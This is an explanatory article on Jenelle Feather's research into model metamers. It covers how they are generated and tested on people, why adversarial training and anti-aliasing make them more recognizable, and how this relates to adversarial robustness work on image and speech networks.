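# Jenelle Feather on adversarial robustness and human-recognizable model metamers

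## How model metamers are made and tested on people

Jenelle Feather is a computational neuroscientist who compares artificial neural networks with human sight and hearing. She studied physics and brain science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and finished a doctorate there in 2022. She then held a research fellowship at the Flatiron Institute's Center for Computational Neuroscience. According to *Jenelle Feather*, a profile on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, she has been an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University since 2025 and leads the Laboratory for Computational Perception there.

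Much of her work concerns invariances, which are differences between inputs that don't change how a system responds. People recognize a chair from the front or the side, in sunlight or lamplight, and they recognize a word whoever speaks it. A neural network that labels photographs or transcribes speech has to ignore many of the same differences. Such networks are also the leading models of human sight and hearing, and one explanation for their success is that they have acquired the same invariances as people.

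Some evidence already counted against that explanation. Added noise, or a small shift of the whole image, can change a network's answer without changing a person's. But Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that such tests measure only the network's final answer, so they cannot locate the fault inside the network. Each test also requires the experimenter to guess which difference to try. Feather's method avoids this guess by using the network itself to produce a new stimulus that the network represents almost exactly as it represents a natural one. People then try to recognize the new stimulus.

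### Metamers in color vision

The idea of a metamer comes from the study of color. In *Colorimetry*, Brainard and Stockman define metamers as lights that differ physically but look the same to an observer. They exist because the human retina has only three types of cone, the cells that make color vision possible. A light's spectrum is the amount of energy it carries at each visible wavelength. Each cone type responds to the total over a broad range of wavelengths, so the eye reduces the spectrum to three numbers. If two spectra yield the same three numbers, no later part of the visual system can tell them apart by color.

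Feather (2020) writes this as r = Bx in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, a set of slides on her early results. Here x is the list of energies at each wavelength, B is a table of how sensitive each cone type is to each wavelength, and r is the three cone responses. Two lights x and x′ are metamers when Bx = Bx′. If x lists the energy at 31 wavelengths, B turns 31 numbers into three, which leaves 28 independent ways to change the spectrum without changing r. Television depends on this, because a screen can match the color of sunlight with a mixture of three primaries whose spectrum is very different from the sun's.

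A model metamer applies the same idea to a neural network. The activations at one model stage, a layer or block where researchers read out the network's responses, replace the three cone responses. In an interview with Carnegie Mellon University, Feather says the purpose is to find out whether people also discard the information that a model discards.

### Generating a model metamer

Anyone who knows the table B can compute metamers for cones with linear algebra. That doesn't work for a deep network, which is a long chain of nonlinear operations, so the researchers search for metamers numerically. They start with a reference stimulus, the natural image or sound that the metamer is meant to match. They run it through the network and record the activations A of every unit at the chosen stage. Then they generate white noise, either an image of random pixels or a random waveform, and record its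 activations A′ at the same stage. They chose noise because it isn't biased toward any particular object or word.

The rest is gradient descent, the procedure that ordinarily trains a network by adjusting its weights in many small steps. Here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. At each step a computer calculates how a slight change to every pixel or sound sample would affect the mismatch

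‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

and alters the input in the direction that reduces it. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector, so a value of zero means a perfect match. Each metamer takes 24,000 steps. The largest permitted step starts at 1 and halves after every 3,000 steps, which makes the search coarse at first and fine at the end.

Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. White noise puts many units in that state, where they give the search no slope to follow. Feather and colleagues therefore treated the slope as 1 everywhere at the stage they were matching, and left such units unchanged at other stages. They also left out a term that rewards smooth or natural-looking images, which most earlier work on visualizing networks had included. Such a term makes the images prettier, but their naturalness then comes from the researcher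 and hides what the network ignores.

The search never reaches a perfect match, so the team accepted a metamer only if it met two conditions. First, its activations had to match those of the reference stimulus more closely than would be expected by chance. To measure chance similarity, the researchers compared activations within a million random pairs of natural images or sounds from the training data. The metamer had to match its reference better than every random pair matched on each of three measures: two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is 10 times the base-10 logarithm of Σx² / Σ(x − y)² for activations x and y. (A mismatch of 0.1 in the formula above corresponds to 20 decibels.) Second, the network had to give the metamer the same label as the reference stimulus. Very few stimuli met the first condition and failed the second.

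This is expected, because each stage of a feedforward network computes its output only from the output of the stage before it. If two inputs produce identical activations at the fourth stage, the fifth stage receives the same numbers and must return the same result, and so on up to the final label. In networks with connections that skip stages, the team matched activations only at points where all the branches had rejoined.

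Two inputs that match at the fourth stage may still differ greatly at the first. Once a stage has discarded a difference, no later stage can recover it, so invariance can grow along the network but never shrink. Metamers from early stages tend to look or sound much like the original because the network has discarded little by then. Metamers from late stages can differ from it greatly, and the stage at which people stop recognizing them indicates where the network's invariances begin to differ from human ones.

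### The tests on people

The classical test for a metamer is to ask people whether two stimuli look the same. Feather and colleagues decided against it because it was too strict for their networks, most of which had learned a single task, such as naming the object in a picture. People comparing two pictures can use any visible difference, including irrelevant details in the background. A network could therefore reproduce everything in human vision that serves object recognition and still fail the test. So the team asked people to do the task the network had learned. This test is more lenient, because anyone who cannot recognize a metamer could certainly tell it from the original, so a network that fails it would also fail the classical test.

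For the image experiments, the team took 400 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. There were 25 photographs for each of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle, clock and truck. A participant saw a cross, then a photograph or a metamer, then a patch of noise, for 300 milliseconds each, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing gives the right answer about 6 percent of the time.

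The sound experiments used 400 two-second clips of read speech, each with a different word at its midpoint. Participants typed the word they had heard there, and the response box accepted any of 793 words, so guessing was almost useless. In the image experiments, participants had to choose among 16 pictures, and people can score above chance on such a task even when the images are badly distorted. A middling score for images is therefore weaker evidence of recognition than the same score for speech.

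About 20 people took part in each experiment online. The researchers chose that number after a pilot study with images indicated that 18 participants would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect they planned to analyze. Each participant saw or heard each of the 400 sources only once, as either the original or a single metamer, so nobody could name a metamer by remembering the original. The team excluded anyone who missed more than one of 16 easy check questions, and participants in the sound experiments first had to pass a test to confirm that they were wearing headphones. Online scores for natural images and speech were about as high as those in the laboratory, where people had named 89 percent of the images and 86 percent of the words.

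### What people recognized

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made the first images from five well-known networks trained to label ImageNet photographs. These were CORnet-S, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and AlexNet, according to the study's preprint, *Model metamers illuminate divergences between biological and artificial neural networks* (2022). Four of the five then ranked among the top eleven on a benchmark of how well models predict neural responses, so these were serious candidates as models of the visual system. The team later added five networks trained on much larger datasets.

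For all ten networks, people recognized metamers from early stages but did worse at later ones, scoring close to chance at the last stages. The networks still labeled the same metamers as accurately as natural photographs, as the second condition guaranteed. Most late-stage metamers looked like noise. "They're really not recognizable at all by humans," Feather said in the McGovern Institute's *Study*, MIT's news account of the work. Feather and colleagues also found no reliable pattern in people's wrong answers at the late stages, as there might have been if, say, a metamer of a bear had still looked like some kind of animal.

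Two auditory networks gave a similar result. Both had learned to identify the middle word of a clip from its cochleagram, a picture of sound energy over time and frequency that imitates the output of the inner ear. Human recognition dropped sharply for metamers from the late stages, which sounded like noise.

The measurements suggest that the search worked and did not simply leave the noise more or less as it started. The activations of metamer and reference stimulus typically correlated at close to 1, and differences in how well they matched did not predict which metamers people could recognize. Other search procedures changed the look of the metamers somewhat without making them much easier to name. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019), the conference paper that introduced the method, had already reported the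 same decline in recognizability from early to deep layers in both image and audio networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) extended the analysis to further networks, including a newer design called a vision transformer, and again found the late-layer metamers of single networks unrecognizable.

### Two explanations that failed

All these networks were trained on labels, but animals learn mostly without them. A child sees many dogs and hears the word for only some of them. The networks' strange invariances might therefore have come from training on categories. Metamers can test this because making one requires only a network's activations, not a classifier. Feather and colleagues generated metamers from four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar representations to different views of one image, such as two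 crops of a photograph. This training explicitly teaches them to ignore the differences between views. At intermediate stages, some of these networks produced more recognizable metamers than their label-trained counterparts did, but recognition was still low, and it again approached chance by the final stages. The invariances they learned were still largely not shared by people.

The second candidate was texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by surface texture, while people rely on shape, so an elephant's skin may matter more to a network's answer than its outline. Training on Stylized ImageNet can weaken this tendency. In this version of the dataset, each photograph is repainted in the style of another picture, which makes its texture a poor guide to the label. The team tested two networks trained this way, a ResNet50 and an AlexNet, and found their metamers as unrecognizable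 as those of the ordinary versions. With 21 participants, the test could have missed a small benefit, but if texture were the main cause, people would have recognized the metamers of the retrained networks far more often.

### What passing and failing mean

If a network had the same invariances as human vision, people would recognize every one of its metamers, from every stage, as belonging to the same category as the reference stimulus. A network that fails this test is therefore ruled out as an account of how people recognize things, though passing would not confirm it. This holds even though the search starts from noise and may find some metamers more readily than others, because a network with human invariances would have no unrecognizable metamers to find. Uneven sampling could contribute to differences in score between failing networks. Feather and colleagues say that they know of no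 reason to suspect this but cannot fully exclude it.

The brain may have representations similar to a network's even when people can't recognize the network's metamers. For example, people appear to use averages of sound over time when they listen to textures such as rain, but speech metamers that preserve only such averages are unrecognizable. The brain evidently computes much more than those averages.

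Passing the recognition test proves much less than failing it. A model that merely copied its input would pass, because its only metamer would be the original itself, but it would explain nothing about perception. Good scores at a network's early stages are weak evidence for the same reason, since the metamers there are recognizable mainly because they are near copies. A late-stage metamer that looked plainly different from the original but still looked like a bear would be more impressive. The recognition test alone can't distinguish these two cases, so the team suggests adding a classical test of whether people perceive the metamer and the original as the same.

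The test also cannot detect the reverse fault, where a network responds to a difference that people ignore. The best-known cases are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to change the model's decision while people barely notice. Engineers train networks to resist them mostly for security, but this training also turned out to make metamers easier for people to recognize.

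## How adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable

In adversarial training, a network learns from inputs that an algorithm has altered to make it fail. Feather's team used the version from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Aleksander Mądry also co-authored the 2023 metamer study.

### The training procedure

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network's answer for the input x is far from the correct label y. Adversarial training adds a small perturbation δ to the input and judges the network by the worst perturbation allowed:

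min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over examples, and ε is the maximum size of a perturbation. The formula describes two alternating steps. First, the weights stay fixed during a search for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Then the perturbation stays fixed while an ordinary training step adjusts the weights to move the network's output toward the original label. For example, if a perturbation makes the network classify a dog as a cat, the network trains on the perturbed picture with the label "dog". The steps repeat with new perturbations because the old ones may not work against the new weights.

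The search in the first step is called projected gradient descent. The computer calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss, then moves every pixel a small amount in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds ε, it replaces the image with the nearest permitted one. It then repeats these steps. Unlike the search for a metamer, this search keeps the image close to the original and is designed to change the network's response.

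Such a search could miss the worst perturbation, and the network would then train against weak examples. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the search 100,000 times from random points around each of five images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the losses were almost the same, which suggests that much worse perturbations are hard to find by following gradients. The training helped, but their best network for small color photographs still classified only 46 percent of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

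There are two common ways to measure the size of a perturbation. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 4/255 allows each value to change by up to four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an L2 limit of 3, a perturbation spread evenly over a color image of 224 by 224 pixels can change each value by about two brightness steps.

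### Why a benefit was not guaranteed

Feather and colleagues describe an adversarial example as "the converse of a model metamer". An adversarial example contains a perturbation that changes the network's response but that people don't notice. An unrecognizable metamer differs from the original image in ways that are obvious to people but don't change the network's response. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to changes people don't notice, but this doesn't necessarily make it respond to the differences they do.

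A robust network gives the label "bear" to a photograph of a bear and to the small set of images around it that people can't tell apart from the photograph. The same network may also respond to some patch of noise exactly as it responds to the photograph. The formula doesn't directly penalize this, because training never uses images farther than ε from a real example. In the extreme case, a network that ignored its input would be immune to every perturbation, and every image would be a metamer of every other. Having to label the training images correctly rules out that extreme, but not milder versions of it.

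Earlier visualizations of what adversarially trained networks represent had looked more natural than those from standard-trained networks, which hinted that adversarial training might make metamers more recognizable. But researchers had not measured whether people could recognize metamers from these networks.

### Image networks

The 2023 experiments included five adversarially trained image networks, three ResNet50s and two AlexNets. One ResNet50 was trained with an L2 perturbation limit of 3, and the other two with L∞ limits of 4/255 and 8/255. Feather and colleagues tested each design on 20 people and compared every adversarially trained network with a standard-trained network of the same design.

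People recognized the metamers of all five adversarially trained networks more often than those of standard-trained networks. The F statistic, which compares the effect of training with the inconsistency among participants, was above 104 in every case. With 20 participants, a value of about 4.4 is normally enough for statistical significance. Partial η², the share of variation associated with the type of training after setting aside other sources of variation, was above 0.85.

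These numbers indicate that the benefit was very consistent from person to person, but they don't measure how many more metamers people recognized. A follow-up experiment on AlexNet gives a better idea of the size of the benefit. Metamers from the final stage of an adversarially trained AlexNet were about as recognizable as metamers from the third of eight stages in an AlexNet trained with random perturbations. People named final-stage metamers from the network trained with random perturbations no better than chance.

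Recognizability also varied widely between images, which the averages do not show. The examples the team chose to illustrate this range include metamers that every viewer named correctly and others that no viewer did, each with at least eight responses. The late-stage metamers of every adversarially trained network were still less recognizable than natural photographs, even though viewers had only 16 categories to choose from.

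To test whether training on any slightly corrupted images would have the same effect as adversarial training, the team trained further networks with perturbations of the same size but in random directions. Such training usually gives little protection against adversarial examples, because random changes rarely hit on a network's weaknesses. It also did little to make metamers more recognizable. In every matched comparison, people recognized the metamers of the adversarially trained network more often (F > 121, partial η² > 0.86), so the benefit depends on choosing perturbations that exploit the network's current errors.

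### Smoothing the image instead of retraining the network

Metamers from adversarially trained networks look less like noise, which suggests a simpler explanation for why they are more recognizable. Standard-trained networks may give too much weight to fine detail, and the search that generates their metamers may add high-frequency speckle that hides a recognizable object. If so, smoothing the image during the search should make metamers as recognizable as adversarial training does.

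Feather and colleagues tested this on a standard-trained AlexNet, using a method from earlier work on visualizing networks. They added two penalties to the mismatch that the search minimizes. The first grows with the squared difference between neighboring pixels, which favors smooth images. The second grows when pixel values are far from the average, which keeps the image within a normal range.

The team chose settings that gave smoothing a good chance of making metamers recognizable. It set the strength of the second penalty by judging which value made a few examples most recognizable. It also varied the smoothness penalty by stage, because strong smoothing made the match worse at early stages. At the strongest setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first stage met the matching criteria. When the first smoothed images came out too gray, the team added a second condition in which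 the search took steps 16 times as large.

Smoothing made the standard-trained network's metamers more recognizable (F above 131), but they were still far less recognizable than natural images. They were also less recognizable than metamers that the team generated without smoothing from an adversarially trained network (F above 80), so adversarial training does more than remove speckle.

Even if smoothing had closed the gap, it would not have shown that the network had human invariances. A smoothness penalty biases the search toward metamers that look natural, but the noisy ones still exist, and the network still responds to them as it does to the photograph. A different penalty could just as easily bias the search toward unrecognizable images and make a network with human invariances appear to lack them. Smoothing also made the activations match less closely, so some of the improvement in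 appearance came from a looser match. For sound, the equivalent penalty isn't obvious.

### Speech networks

The team repeated the experiment with its two speech networks, CochResNet50 and CochCNN9. Both use a fixed stage to turn the sound waveform into a cochleagram, and training changes only the later stages. The team could therefore add perturbations during training to either the waveform or the cochleagram.

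Adversarially perturbing the waveform during training made metamers more recognizable in four of five cases. The effects were smaller than for images, with F above 9.26 and partial η² above 0.33. The exception was CochResNet50 with an L2 limit of 1, whose metamers people recognized about as often as those of the standard-trained version (F = 0.29, P = 0.59). The same network benefited when the limit was 0.5, so larger perturbations don't always produce more recognizable metamers. Random perturbations again did not give the same benefit.

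Perturbing the cochleagram worked better. For both designs, people recognized the metamers of the resulting networks far more often than those of standard-trained networks (F above 102, partial η² above 0.84, about the same values as in the image experiments). Cochleagram training also gave the networks substantial robustness to adversarial changes in the waveform, even though the training had not included such changes.

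Feather and colleagues also report that cochleagram training produced more recognizable metamers than waveform training did, although the evidence here is weaker (F above 4.6). L2 limits on waveforms and cochleagrams are not comparable. The team chose both to be large enough to make the network robust but small enough to let it learn the task. According to the preprint's list of conditions, the waveform-trained CochResNet50 in this experiment had a limit of 1, and that version had shown no benefit over standard training. The result for CochCNN9 is more informative, because its waveform-trained version had improved on standard training and cochleagram training still did better.

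The experiments don't explain the difference. The reason may be that limiting changes to the cochleagram comes closer to limiting changes a listener would hear, because the cochleagram imitates the signal that leaves the inner ear. Two waveforms can differ a great deal, sample by sample, and sound nearly the same.

As with images, the improvement was only partial. Many metamers from the late stages of adversarially trained speech networks remained unrecognizable. In every image or speech model the team tested, late-stage metamers were less recognizable than natural images or speech.

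### A resemblance to peripheral vision

These experiments show that adversarial training changes a network's invariances, but they don't show what the new invariances are like. When Feather's team tested the metamers on other networks, the results suggested that the training removes some idiosyncratic invariances, meaning those a network shares with neither other networks nor people. Robustness itself doesn't seem to make metamers more recognizable, since the most robust networks don't reliably have the most recognizable metamers.

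Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, looked for a counterpart in human peripheral vision. People see much less detail away from the center of gaze. According to one influential account, peripheral vision keeps only summaries of the texture in each region, such as how much fine vertical structure it contains, and loses the exact arrangement. A scrambled image can therefore look identical to the original from the corner of the eye but different when viewed directly.

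Harrington and Deza synthesized images that matched photographs at the second-to-last layer of two ResNet50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. For comparison they used texforms, which are images generated by a model of peripheral vision to preserve an object's coarse layout and local texture statistics. Twelve students kept their eyes on the center of a screen while images appeared at various distances to the side. In one task they saw three images in turn, for a tenth of a second each, and picked the odd one out. In the other they saw an image at the center and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it. Both tasks are versions of the classical metamer test rather than Feather's recognition test.

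The students could distinguish the standard-trained network's images from the original photographs almost perfectly at every distance from the center of gaze. With the adversarially trained network's images, they did worse as the images moved outward, and they were close to guessing slightly beyond 30 degrees. Their performance on texforms declined in much the same way. The adversarially trained network also classified texforms correctly almost twice as often as the standard-trained one.

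Harrington and Deza conclude that adversarially trained networks capture something of what peripheral vision computes. The similarity between the two declines is less striking because the researchers had already tuned the texforms to be about as distorted as the adversarially trained network's images, according to a software measure of image quality. But they didn't tune the texforms to match how performance would change across the visual field, and performance on the standard-trained network's images didn't decline at all.

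If the conclusion is right, it may help explain why the improvement is only partial. Harrington and Deza point out that models of peripheral vision based on texture summaries don't account for how people recognize objects at the center of gaze. A network with similar representations could keep enough layout and texture to make its metamers more recognizable but still lose details that people need. Children don't go through anything like adversarial training, so Harrington and Deza speculate that people become robust by learning to recognize objects both directly and from the corner of the eye, though they did not test this idea.

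### Which small changes the networks respond to

In *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (2024), Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues later studied the effect of adversarial training by measuring how strongly networks respond to very small changes in a natural image. Metamers, by contrast, show which differences a network ignores, however large they are.

Their measure is based on Fisher information, a statistical quantity that indicates how well an ideal observer could detect a slight change in an image from a noisy response to it. Neural networks give the same response every time, so the team assumed that equal, independent noise affects every activation. The sensitivity to a small distortion v then becomes

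d(v) = ‖Jv‖

where J is a table of how much each activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. J plays the same role as the table B in the color example, but it is valid only very close to one image. If Jv = 0, the network ignores the distortion v, at least while it is small.

There are too many possible distortions to test them all, so the method finds the two that best distinguish a group of networks. For each network, it calculates log[d(u)/d(v)], which is positive if the network responds more to distortion u and negative if it responds more to v. It then adjusts u and v to make this value vary as much as possible across the group. For example, u and v separate two networks well if one responds four times as strongly to u as to v and the other does the reverse, but they don't separate networks that have the same ratio. Because the method uses a ratio, a network doesn't count as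 more sensitive just because all its activations are larger.

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues applied the method to several layers of standard-trained and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet50, using 100 images. The two distortions distinguished the networks by how they were trained, not by their architecture. Most layers of the standard-trained networks responded more to a distortion that looks like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks responded more to smooth changes in patches of color or to shading around edges.

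In the same comparison with networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, the repainted photographs meant to weaken reliance on texture, the distortions instead separated AlexNet from ResNet50, regardless of which images the networks had trained on. This agrees with the metamer experiments, in which training on Stylized ImageNet had no detectable effect and adversarial training had a large one.

The finding also suggests why the metamers of standard-trained networks look like noise. At each step, the search for a metamer changes the input mainly in directions that strongly affect the activations. If those directions look like noise, the search can match the activations by adding and rearranging noise, without producing an outline or a shaded surface. In an adversarially trained network, the changes that strongly affect the activations look more like parts of a picture. This explanation remains a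 conjecture, because the team measured sensitivity close to natural photographs and the metamer search begins far from them.

The study also does not show that the adversarially trained networks' sensitivities are closer to human ones. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues did not run an experiment on people with these networks, and they describe their comparisons with human perception as qualitative. They propose adding each distortion to a photograph in increasing amounts until a person notices it. The ratio between the two amounts would show whether people are more sensitive to the noise or to the shading, and so which group of networks human sight resembles.

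## Reduced aliasing, and why robustness does not predict recognizability

Adversarial training changes the examples a network learns from. Feather's team also made metamers more recognizable by redesigning how the network shrinks its input from stage to stage.

### How networks alias

Aliasing occurs when a system samples a signal too coarsely, so that different fine patterns become identical. Suppose a stage keeps every other value it receives, starting with the first. The striped pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 and the plain pattern 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1, which makes them metamers for that stage. If the stage first averages each pair of neighbors, the stripes become 0.5, 0.5 and the plain pattern still becomes 1, 1.

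Averaging discards information too, since uniform gray would also give 0.5, 0.5. But with averaging, stripes too fine for the coarser grid become gray instead of solid white, and gray is roughly how they look to a person from a distance. In general, samples preserve a repeating pattern only if there are more than two of them per cycle (the sampling theorem). Engineers therefore blur away the finest detail with a lowpass filter before they sample a signal.

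Many neural networks omit this step. Some use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighborhood and would also turn both patterns above into 1, 1. Others use strided convolutions, which apply a filter only at every second or third position. In their 2019 study, Feather and colleagues saw a faint grid in early-layer metamers from two image networks with strided convolutions, and aliasing is a plausible cause.

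They tried to reduce aliasing in a speech network with five convolutional layers. They replaced max pooling with a weighted average that gives the center of each neighborhood the most weight. Where a convolution had skipped positions, they applied it at every position and then averaged. Sixteen listeners tried to identify words in the metamers, with 587 possible answers. The modified network's metamers were more recognizable, but those from its deepest layers remained unrecognizable.

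Metamers from an untrained copy of the modified network stayed recognizable through all the convolutional layers. Training therefore adds invariances that people don't share, and better sampling alone doesn't prevent this. When the same architecture learned to label background sounds instead of words, its speech metamers became unrecognizable at earlier layers. Metamers from a network that learned both tasks were no less recognizable than those from one that learned only words.

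### Two equally robust networks

The 2023 study applied the idea to images and compared it with another way of making a network robust. LowpassAlexNet is AlexNet with filtering added to reduce aliasing. VOneAlexNet has a front end modeled on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The front end's fixed filters each respond to edges of a particular orientation and width, and the designers added noise to these responses during training.

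Feather and colleagues measured how accurately each network classified images under adversarial perturbations of several types and sizes. The two networks did not differ significantly in robustness (P > 0.1 for every perturbation type), and both were much more robust than ordinary AlexNet. They were also comparably resistant to images altered to produce internal activations matching those of an image from another class.

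However, twenty people recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's (F = 71.7, partial η² above 0.79). Reducing aliasing helped mostly at intermediate stages and improved metamers from the final stages little. Other networks also recognized LowpassAlexNet's intermediate-stage metamers more often, which suggests that reducing aliasing removes some idiosyncratic invariances.

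The comparison shows that two networks can be equally robust even though their intermediate stages discard very different information. A robustness score depends on the network's final answer, so it can easily fail to reflect an improvement at an intermediate stage. The comparison is weaker evidence about the final stages and involves only one basic architecture.

### Robustness scores across many networks

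Feather and colleagues therefore looked at larger groups of networks, comparing each network's adversarial robustness with how often people recognized metamers from its final stage. The correlation was 0.73 across 26 image networks and 0.63 across 17 speech networks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Both figures mostly reflect a gap between adversarially trained networks and the others. The adversarially trained networks are more robust and have more recognizable metamers, so pooling the two groups produces a correlation even if robustness and recognizability are unrelated within each group. Such a correlation can't show whether robustness itself makes metamers recognizable or whether adversarial training produces both separately.

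Feather and colleagues compared robustness and metamer recognizability across 25 adversarially trained image networks from a well-known robustness evaluation. Both measures varied considerably, but the correlation between them was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099). The researchers conclude that something about the training procedure, rather than robustness itself, makes metamers more recognizable.

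Robustness and metamer recognizability may still be related. With only 25 networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. But a robustness score is a poor guide to how recognizable a network's metamers are, since the measured correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between networks.

Robustness to unusual images also did not predict metamer recognizability. Networks trained on photographs often fail on line drawings, silhouettes and images with only their fine detail left, all of which people recognize well. Training on much larger datasets reduces this weakness. Across 26 image networks, scores on two benchmarks of such unusual images had slightly negative correlations with metamer recognizability (−0.16 and −0.17), and neither was significant.

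### Why a network can pass one test and fail the other

Feather and colleagues explain these results in terms of sets of stimuli. A network can be robust without passing the metamer test, and can pass the metamer test without being robust. Robustness requires the network to label as "bear" every image that people can't distinguish from a photograph of a bear, while the metamer test requires people to see a bear in every image that produces the same activations in the network as the photograph.

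As an invented example, suppose each stimulus consists of two numbers, a signal a and noise b. People can tell the class from the sign of a if b is within ±1, and recognize nothing if it is outside that range. The reference stimulus is (1, 0).

Model A represents only a, and its answer depends only on the sign of a. Changing b can't alter that answer, so small amounts of noise never cause an error. But the model represents (1, 50) exactly as it represents (1, 0), and people can't recognize (1, 50).

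Model B represents both numbers and classifies by the sign of a + 10b. At its representation stage, the only metamer of (1, 0) is (1, 0) itself, so the model passes the metamer test there. But (1, −0.2) gives 1 − 2 = −1 and so the wrong class, although people would ignore such a small amount of noise. Metamers reveal this fault only at the decision stage, where (−9, 1) gives the same total as (1, 0) even though people assign it to the opposite class.

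Standard robustness benchmarks apply small changes to natural inputs, so they would reveal Model B's flaw but not Model A's. Researchers who want a network to ignore the same differences as people also need to look for large changes that leave its response the same. They can't assume that progress on one problem will carry over to the other.

### Do adversarial changes affect people?

The argument's premise that adversarial changes make no difference to people is only approximately true. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed 389 people pairs of images made from the same photograph. The researchers had altered one image to push networks toward a wrong category, such as cat, and the other toward a different one, such as truck. Participants had unlimited time to choose the more cat-like image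 or, in other blocks of trials, the more truck-like one.

When pixel values changed by at most two of 255 steps, people made the choice that matched the alteration on 52 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This bias was statistically reliable and grew with larger changes. A network that was not used to generate the two-step alterations made the matching choice on 85.3 percent of trials. Even with changes of up to 16 steps, people made relatively few errors when they classified single images.

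Researchers had previously disagreed about whether people and networks respond similarly to adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported that people could anticipate the labels networks would give to a wide range of these images, including some that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and that people seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as color. When the team controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell close to chance.

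The paired design of Veerabadran and colleagues partly answers this objection. People's choices depended on which category the question named, so they weren't simply picking whichever image looked more distorted. The effect is also too small to undermine the distinction between robustness and recognizability, because people still see the original object. It does suggest that a network that matched people would shift slightly in the same direction as they do, rather than being perfectly insensitive to adversarial changes.

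### Excessive invariance

Researchers who study adversarial attacks had already described a fault like Model A's. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an input changed so that people would label it differently but the network's response stays the same. A network with such examples is excessively invariant, because it ignores differences that matter to the task. "Norm-bounded" refers to the usual limit ε on the size of a perturbation.

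One of their examples is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This step removes most small perturbations, which makes the classifier very robust. But it can also make an image that people read as a 4 identical to a 1, if the strokes that distinguish them are faint enough.

The same blind spot can cause both kinds of failure. Jacobsen and colleagues consider points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier uses a point's distance from the center to decide which sphere it lies on, but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates when computing that distance. It is almost always right on ordinary test points. Yet an attacker can enlarge the ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until it lies on the outer one, and the classifier's answer won't change. The attacker can also shrink the other 490 coordinates of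 a point on the outer sphere and enlarge the ignored ones to keep it there, which makes the classifier assign it to the inner sphere.

They also tested real classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each test digit, an algorithm searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the test digit to resemble that image. One version of the attack changed about 26 pixels on average, and the other changed every pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When forty people judged the results, the first version changed the digit they saw in 55 percent of cases and the second in 21 percent.

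Jacobsen and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to these changes than ordinary ones. On successful attacks of the first kind, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 54 percent of the time. One classifier designed to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed only 38 percent of the time, but another robust classifier agreed 58 percent of the time. On attacks of the second kind, the ordinary classifier never agreed with people, so the robust ones could not do worse.

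A year later, largely the same team provided stronger evidence in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They attacked a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87 percent of test digits as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Within that limit, the classifier agreed with people on 60 percent of the digits altered by an algorithm and 12 percent of those the researchers altered by hand. The guarantee held, but it forced the classifier to keep its original answer even when the changes had turned the digit into a different one.

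The problem arises when ε is larger than the smallest change that would make people see a different object. If ε is smaller, larger changes that people ignore may still fool the network. No single ε works for every image, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

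These results can be reconciled with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable, because the perturbations differ greatly in size. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, while the ResNet50 in Feather's experiments was adversarially trained on changes of at most 3. Within that limit, a network rarely learns to ignore a change of object. Tramèr and colleagues expect the tradeoff to appear for photographs once researchers can train networks to withstand much larger changes.

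Failure also means different things in the two lines of work. Tramèr and colleagues count only small changes that turn one recognizable digit into another. A metamer that looks like noise would not count, because people don't assign it to any class.

### Newer tests of robust networks

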